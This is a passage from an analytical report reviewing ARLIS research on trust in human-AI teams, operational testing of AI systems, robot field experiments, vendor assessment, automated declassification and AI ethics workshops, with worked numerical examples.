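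To test the idea in use, the team is adapting an online testbed called MASTOPIA. It combines OpenAI's GPT models with document retrieval, which finds relevant passages in a collection and passes them to the model to use in its answer. The documents are fictional news reports from the VAST Challenge, the same competition that supplied READIT's data. Participants use the language model to help them find a terrorist threat and its details among hundreds of documents.

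In the planned study, 110 members of the general public will use either a high-responsivity or a low-responsivity version. This should give far more statistical power than 23 analysts did, though the participants will lack an analyst's training and habits. Each person will work with one AI, which is not a team by the ARLIS definition. Chiou and Lee chose this pairing because it is the smallest unit in which they can study responsivity.

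According to ARLIS's *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems*, the researchers will record what participants do and how they communicate with the AI. They will use measures from research on team cognition to track how the person and the AI depend on each other over time, and will assess how quickly and how well the pair handles the task. These records could show changes that a questionnaire at the end might miss, such as someone no longer opening source documents after a run of helpful answers.

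The hypothesis is that more responsive systems earn more trust, and that more trust leads to better performance. Salehi and colleagues found some support for a similar link between MAST features and trust, but not for the link between trust and performance. AI TEST therefore has to show that responsivity has an effect that transparency did not.

So far only pilot findings are public. Lee and colleagues report that the high-responsivity version got higher and more consistent MATRIX scores, and that questions were easier to interpret when the wording fitted the task. They also found evidence that people copied and pasted responses. If participants pasted the model's answers into their reports, a good report would be weak evidence of the person's own contribution. The pilot findings don't cover task performance, and a search in late 2026 found no results from the full experiment, so the hypothesis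 is untested. Some details may stay private even after the study ends, since one of the testbed's developers writes on a personal project page, *Mastopia*, that the specific methods, data and interface designs are confidential.

ARLIS shares the credit with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supported the pilot project that developed the first criteria. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge a government agreement called Tradewinds for part of the work. They describe the ARLIS-funded project as ongoing research that uses MASTOPIA to relate responsivity to people's behavior.

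### Faster adoption and deserved trust

Marble hopes that this research will produce "better systems that people adopt quickly with less training". That aim is reasonable if the tool works, but analysts can also learn from training what a tool gets wrong. If the tool is pleasant and attentive, they may have less reason to find out for themselves.

One MATRIX item covers whether the machine adapts to a person's tendencies. Suppose an analyst usually interprets troop movements as exercises. A tool that learns this might open each summary with the reports that support that interpretation, and the analyst would find it quick, relevant and easy to work with. The tool could score well on that item and still make the analyst more likely to miss a surprise attack.

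As a partial answer, Chiou and Lee's criteria require a responsive machine to communicate its limitations when they matter, rather than leave them in a terms-of-use document. It must also put the shared goal, such as a commander's, ahead of the user's wishes. A tool that catered to the analyst's expectations would fail on alignment, even if it adapted well to the analyst's habits.

They also have good reason not to rely on transparency alone, because too much information can tire people, who may then let the machine do the work and feel less responsible for it. The READIT results are at least consistent with this, since the analysts with more information took longer and did no better.

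A tool can warn only about limitations it can detect. If a language model misinterprets a slang term but summarizes the report fluently, it gives no warning, and the user may not notice the error and so can't lower the rating. The same problem affects the item on whether the machine detects what a person has missed. If both overlook a report, the person can't tell that the machine failed. User ratings can therefore be too high in the most important cases, where errors go unnoticed.

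MASTOPIA could expose this problem because its researchers know the right answer. They could make four versions of the assistant by giving both the more and the less responsive one an accurate and an error-prone form. If responsivity helps people calibrate their trust, participants should be more skeptical of the error-prone assistant when it is responsive. If they accept more of its mistakes, responsivity is raising their trust beyond what the tool's accuracy justifies. Even with only two versions, one more responsive than the other, the researchers would have to check that both are right equally often, or they might credit responsivity with the effect of better answers.

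Evidence from outside ARLIS supports observing how people use an AI tool as well as asking them about it. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) describes experiments on how people use AI recommendations. Hood, who worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, did the research as a fellow at National Intelligence University. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI explained its recommendations more fully. They also reported relying on it more, but their actual reliance did not increase. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have wrongly attributed the improvement to greater reliance.

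Participants were also more accurate and disliked the AI less when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. People who considered themselves nonexperts were more likely to accept the AI's advice when its presentation changed each time, though a change in presentation is not a good reason to accept advice.

Hood concludes that agencies should assess both the AI's error rate and how well people and the AI perform together. For the border tool, that would mean giving the same reports to comparable analysts with and without the tool, running the tool alone, and grading all the answers against what actually happened. A trust questionnaire could then help explain the results. For example, if analysts using an accurate tool did worse than the tool alone, low trust scores would suggest that they were ignoring good advice.

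## Testing and choosing AI systems for operational use

A tool that does well in a study with fictional documents can still fail in the office that adopts it. In January 2021, ARLIS held a workshop on operational testing, which means trying a system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. According to ARLIS's report on the workshop, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the aim was to identify the most serious problems in testing AI and autonomous systems and to explore solutions. The report is on ARLIS's public website, although its header marks it as not for public release. A search found no released version.

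The report identifies two critical challenges. Test methods that work for conventional systems don't suit AI, and intended users may ignore an AI system or rely on it too much. The report's nine recommendations include testing the person and the machine as one system, measuring what matters to the mission instead of what is easy to count, matching test conditions to conditions of use, and continuing to test after deployment. It leaves the ethics of developing and using these systems unresolved. All of this is expert advice that ARLIS did not test in an experiment.

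### Why AI is harder to test than ordinary software

A tester can check a program that converts dates by comparing each output with a written specification. Sandeep Neema, then a program manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told the workshop that systems that learn have no such document. His part of the first panel's slides, *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), includes the line "Data is the specification!" For example, developers of a tool that sorts intelligence reports supply examples of important ones, and the software infers a rule from them. If none of the examples resemble a new report, the tester has no document that defines the right answer for it.

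Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, noted that such systems can encounter an enormous number of situations. If reports differ in just 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether they contain slang or came through a translator, there are 2^20 possible combinations, or more than a million.

Testers can check a random sample of reports, but even modest assurance requires a large sample. To be 95 percent confident that a tool mishandles fewer than 1 report in 100, a tester needs about 300 correct results in a row, since a tool with a 1 percent error rate would produce that less than 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). That assurance applies only to reports like those in the sample.

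The Pentagon usually rates a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level. An AI model might reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). The scale also doesn't explicitly account for data quality or whether people trust the system.

One response is to build AI that keeps learning in use. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist who had run DARPA's program on this kind of AI, showed the workshop a test in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The testers changed the terrain during play, moved the goals and turned allies into enemies. Siegelmann argued that a system that stops learning is brittle and easy to attack, while adaptive ones are "smarter and impossible to predict". Unpredictability may help against an enemy,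 but it is a serious problem for testers, because earlier results may no longer apply once the system has changed.

Neema's program at DARPA, Assured Autonomy, aimed to make testing more manageable with an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to evidence. Some of the evidence is conditional. For the report-sorting tool, the claim might be that it misses at most 5 percent of important reports. A test can support that claim only if new reports resemble those in the test. A separate monitor checks this condition during use. If an unfamiliar dialect appears, the monitor warns the analysts that the claim no longer holds, and they could return to keyword search until someone tests the tool on that dialect.

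DARPA designed the program for vehicles on land, in the air and underwater, so it needs some adaptation for analysis. A vehicle's monitor can often detect a problem from the vehicle's sensors. A monitor for an analysis tool can detect unfamiliar words, but would have more trouble detecting an enemy's deception in familiar ones.

Zacharias also recommended testing the human-machine team as a single system, which for analysts means measuring how well they and the AI perform together. Pinelis (2021), who led AI testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, listed ARLIS among six organizations researching test methods for human-machine teaming and for fitting systems to their users. The list does not show what these organizations had achieved.

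Around the same time, ARLIS described plans for a testbed where intelligence agencies could see how a tool affects a whole mission and anticipate how it might do harm. It was also building a laboratory for usability tests inside its secure facility. Zacharias had named a shortage of experienced testers as another obstacle. The *DTEVV Workshop*, which Maryland's MATRIX Lab later held with ARLIS, addressed this shortage by collecting ideas for a curriculum on testing autonomous systems.

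### How strict the tests should be

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the workshop whether AI should meet the same standards as other systems, or higher or lower ones. In the policy panel's slides from *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), he argued that this should depend on the application and on how much confidence people have in the AI method. By that reasoning, a tool that warns of missile launches would need far more evidence than one that sorts old news articles, which could go into use after a short trial.

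Horowitz also warned of "backsliding", in which an accident during adoption turns people against the technology in general. If an agency rushes out a poor summarizer, its analysts may later refuse to use a good one. Even enthusiasts therefore have a reason to test thoroughly.

In a 2023 study for the Air Force, a National Academies committee recommended testing AI throughout its life, rather than separating the developer's tests from later operational tests as traditional weapons programs do. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gives similar guidance in *Pathway to AI Readiness*, which lists questions for an organization to ask itself. These include whether it has chosen measures relevant to the task and its setting, whether it tests both the components and the integrated system, whether it can monitor performance continuously, and whether it has clear indicators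 for when to retire a system.

Criteria for retiring a tool are most useful if an office sets them before adopting it. Once analysts have reorganized their work around a summarizer, withdrawing it is disruptive, and managers will be tempted to explain away a rise in errors. One limit of self-assessment is that the office that wants the tool also judges whether it is ready.

### Robots at Middle River

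ARLIS has also contributed to outdoor trials of autonomous machines. The Army Research Laboratory hosts an annual field experiment at its robotics site in Middle River, Maryland, as part of ArtIAMAS, its program with the university on AI and Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems. The experiments simulate a robotic scouting platoon in the year 2040, according to ARLIS (2023). At the first, in August 2022, ARLIS researchers adapted simulation software for self-driving road vehicles to off-road conditions.

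The event pages from ArtIAMAS (2023), ArtIAMAS (2024) and ArtIAMAS (2025) list what the teams brought in later years.

| Year | Examples of what the teams fielded | ARLIS's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Robots that looked for concealed threats; binoculars for directing drones; legged robots in dense vegetation | A display for the command post, and early work on moving robot simulations to the cloud |
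| 2024 | Ground robots in thick smoke, which people controlled by voice and gesture; drones flying beyond the operator's sight | Helping design the smoke scenario, and running many simulations at once in the cloud |
| 2025 | Robots that assessed casualties; navigation without GPS | None named |

Susan Campbell, who leads ARLIS's work on human-machine teaming, is listed on the 2023 and 2024 pages but not the 2025 one. The pages name only the project leads, so other ARLIS staff may have taken part.

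The smoke scenario is the most relevant to how people work with AI. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) led it. The operators were cadets in officer training who knew military operations but had not worked with robots. The robots carried ordinary and thermal cameras and radar, according to UMBC (2024), and a model that handles both images and text answered a remote operator's questions about what a robot saw. ARLIS (2024) concluded that using these cadets "showed the potential" for giving such systems to teams without robotics experts.

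That conclusion is plausible, but the public accounts of the field experiment include no measurements to support it. They omit the number of cadets, their training time, and how often a robot misunderstood a command. A comparison with experienced robot operators would show how much expertise the task needs. So far, the public accounts show that the teams could demonstrate their systems outdoors, but they provide little evidence of how reliably the systems work.

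Error rates would matter even more for UMBC's 2025 demonstration, because a false alarm could send a soldier into danger needlessly. A four-legged robot followed a soldier and looked for threats, and when it detected one, such as a bunker, it sent the soldier to investigate, according to UMBC's *Dismounted Soldier-Robot Teaming and Threat Response with Multimodal AI* (2025). UMBC called the demonstration a milestone but published no false alarm rate.

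ARLIS researchers also used the field experiment as a setting for their ideas about communication. In *Navigating Team Cognition*, Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023) propose a display called Goal Terrain that shows a team's goals, what each goal depends on, and where events have departed from the plan. In their example, one soldier, two ground robots and a drone must clear a suspicious package from a road before a convoy arrives. The drone can look for a remote detonator or watch for an ambush, but not both. If the team finds a second package, the display would show how the delay affects the convoy and offer alternatives, such as slowing the convoy or sending more help.

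A similar display could help a watch office, where an incoming analyst needs to know which question is urgent and which expectation has just proved wrong. But Goal Terrain is a design concept, and Carraway and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

### Measuring the effects of AI in use

In 2025 ARLIS worked on AI assurance with the CDAO, the Air Force Research Laboratory and its Pentagon sponsor. ARLIS reports that it developed frameworks for measuring how AI systems affect operations, using data that already flowed through Advana, the Pentagon's data and analytics platform. It gave the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, evaluation tools that can be reused on other systems.

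With existing records, an evaluator can follow a tool for months, and analysts don't have to stop work for a test. But it is harder to find out what effect the tool had. Suppose an office's average time to assess a report falls from six hours to four after it adopts a summarizer. If the average at a similar office without the tool also fell, from six hours to five, perhaps because it was a quiet month, the better estimate of the time saved by the tool is one hour, not two. Even this estimate assumes that the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

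Time records also don't measure whether the assessments were right. An office could become faster because its analysts had stopped opening the original reports. To check accuracy, an evaluator would need to grade a sample of assessments against later events, but the answers to many intelligence questions become known late or never.

ARLIS and its university partners also developed "neuro-symbolic" methods for simulating operations, to find risks while a system is at an early stage. These methods combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit rules. In an invented example, an office testing an AI tool could use a neural network to generate realistic reports and typical AI mistakes, with rules specifying that a warning needs two sources and that the day shift starts at seven. Simulating thousands of nights might reveal that mistakes made just before seven usually go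 uncorrected. The office could then change the shift handover before anyone used the tool.

A simulation can find only the failures that its data and rules allow. If the modelers assume that analysts always check the second source, the simulation will never show what happens when they don't. Modelers could check such assumptions by observing real analysts, as the HATIT researchers did.

The annual report presents the measurement frameworks and simulations as outcomes, but it does not describe these methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

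### Choosing among commercial tools

Agencies can often buy AI for open-source intelligence, but they have to compare products whose makers all advertise high accuracy. ARLIS developed the Vendor Capability Assessment Framework to help them do this. ARLIS describes the framework as a standardized model that combines automated analysis with human evaluation and includes measurable performance criteria and responsible AI principles. ARLIS says defense and intelligence programs now use it in their operations.

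The annual report does not list the criteria, and they can determine which product a buyer chooses. In another invented example, a large collection contains 100 important posts. Product A flags 400 posts, including 90 of the important ones. Product B flags 100, including 70 of the important ones. A buyer who scores products by how many important posts they find would choose A.

If the analyst has time to read only 150 posts and A doesn't rank its results, they will find about 34 important posts with A and 70 with B. If they have time to read all 400, A is better, because they will find 90. A fair comparison therefore has to specify the user's workload as well as the test data. It should also use data that the vendors haven't seen, or they could tune their products to the test.

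A common framework lets agencies compare products on the same terms without each inventing its own test. ARLIS says programs have adopted the framework but does not name them. A more informative measure would be whether offices that used the framework chose tools their analysts still found useful a year later.

### AI for reviewing secrets

ARLIS's AI tools for classifying documents also help officials decide which old secrets to release. They use machine learning and language processing, and are meant to make reviews faster, more accurate and more consistent. According to ARLIS, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the government's classification system, highlighted the laboratory's approach to automated declassification review as a model for modernization in its fiscal 2024 report to the president. That would be a meaningful endorsement, but it would not show how often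 the tools make mistakes.

A tool can err by releasing something that still needs protection or by holding back something harmless. Suppose 10,000 pages await review and 100 of them are still sensitive. If a tool flags 95 of the sensitive pages and 990 harmless ones, reviewers read 1,085 pages instead of 10,000, almost 90 percent fewer, but the 8,915 pages that the tool cleared include 5 sensitive ones.

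A spot check of 500 cleared pages, chosen at random, would have only about a one in four chance of finding any of the five mistakes. An agency would have to decide in advance how many such mistakes it could accept, and might keep full human review for the most dangerous subjects, such as weapon designs.

ARLIS says it has "developed and demonstrated" the tools, but it describes only the surrounding framework, Information Security Review and Recommendation (ISRaR), as deployed. ISRaR combines policy, technology and human expertise, and ARLIS is expanding it. In its public account, ARLIS describes a general method and claims better information management, but gives no accuracy figures and doesn't show that the AI tools are in routine use.

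### What the ethics workshops ask of an adopter

ARLIS later held a series of workshops on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI in critical missions, returning to the problem the 2021 workshop had left open. ARLIS lists five recurring themes but gives little more than their names, so what they mean in practice for an office adopting a tool is open to interpretation.

One theme is how environmental and cultural factors affect different kinds of tasks. An office should be wary of relying on a system's good results in another office. A summarizer that suits analysts who have a week to write a study may be useless to watch officers who have ten minutes, and a unit where junior staff rarely contradict their superiors may also be slow to challenge a machine's output.

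The workshops also discussed deviation from protocol. Experienced people sometimes break a rule for good reason, for instance by calling a colleague directly when the official channel is too slow. An office needs to decide when analysts may bypass the tool and whether the tool may ever depart from its instructions. The office should record these departures without automatically punishing them, because frequent departures may mean the procedure is wrong.

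Defining alignment and accountability requires deciding whose goals the tool serves and who answers for the result. John Dickerson, a Maryland computer scientist, had shown the 2021 workshop a way to approach the first question, using software that matches kidney donors with patients as an example. The people affected state their moral priorities, technicians turn these into design options, and the same people then choose an option or revise their priorities. For an intelligence tool, commanders and analysts could decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed attack, instead of leaving that choice to a programmer.

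When discussing responsibility at the 2021 workshop, Ben Shneiderman drew a comparison with the da Vinci surgical system, whose maker tells patients that the surgeon, not a robot, performs the operation. That claim is convincing when the surgeon guides every movement, but an analyst who receives a finished summary of 400 reports has much less control. An office that holds the analyst responsible should therefore provide the time and access needed to check the sources.

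The research also covers the emotional and cognitive side of decisions. Tests with rested volunteers may not predict how people will use a tool at the end of a night shift. Organizations choosing a tool should try it with tired, busy staff and ask about frustration as well as accuracy.

The last theme is moral injury, the lasting distress that people can feel after taking part in, or failing to prevent, something they believe is wrong. An analyst might approve an AI system's identification of a building as a military target and later learn that families were living there. If the analyst had only seconds to respond and no practical way to refuse, requiring their approval exposed them to this distress and did little to protect anyone else. An office adopting such a tool would need to give its analysts the time and authority to say no, and support them after a mistake.

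The published themes record what participants discussed. ARLIS does not say how many people took part and gives no evidence that following any of this advice improved a decision. An office could still use the themes as a list of questions to settle before it signs a contract.
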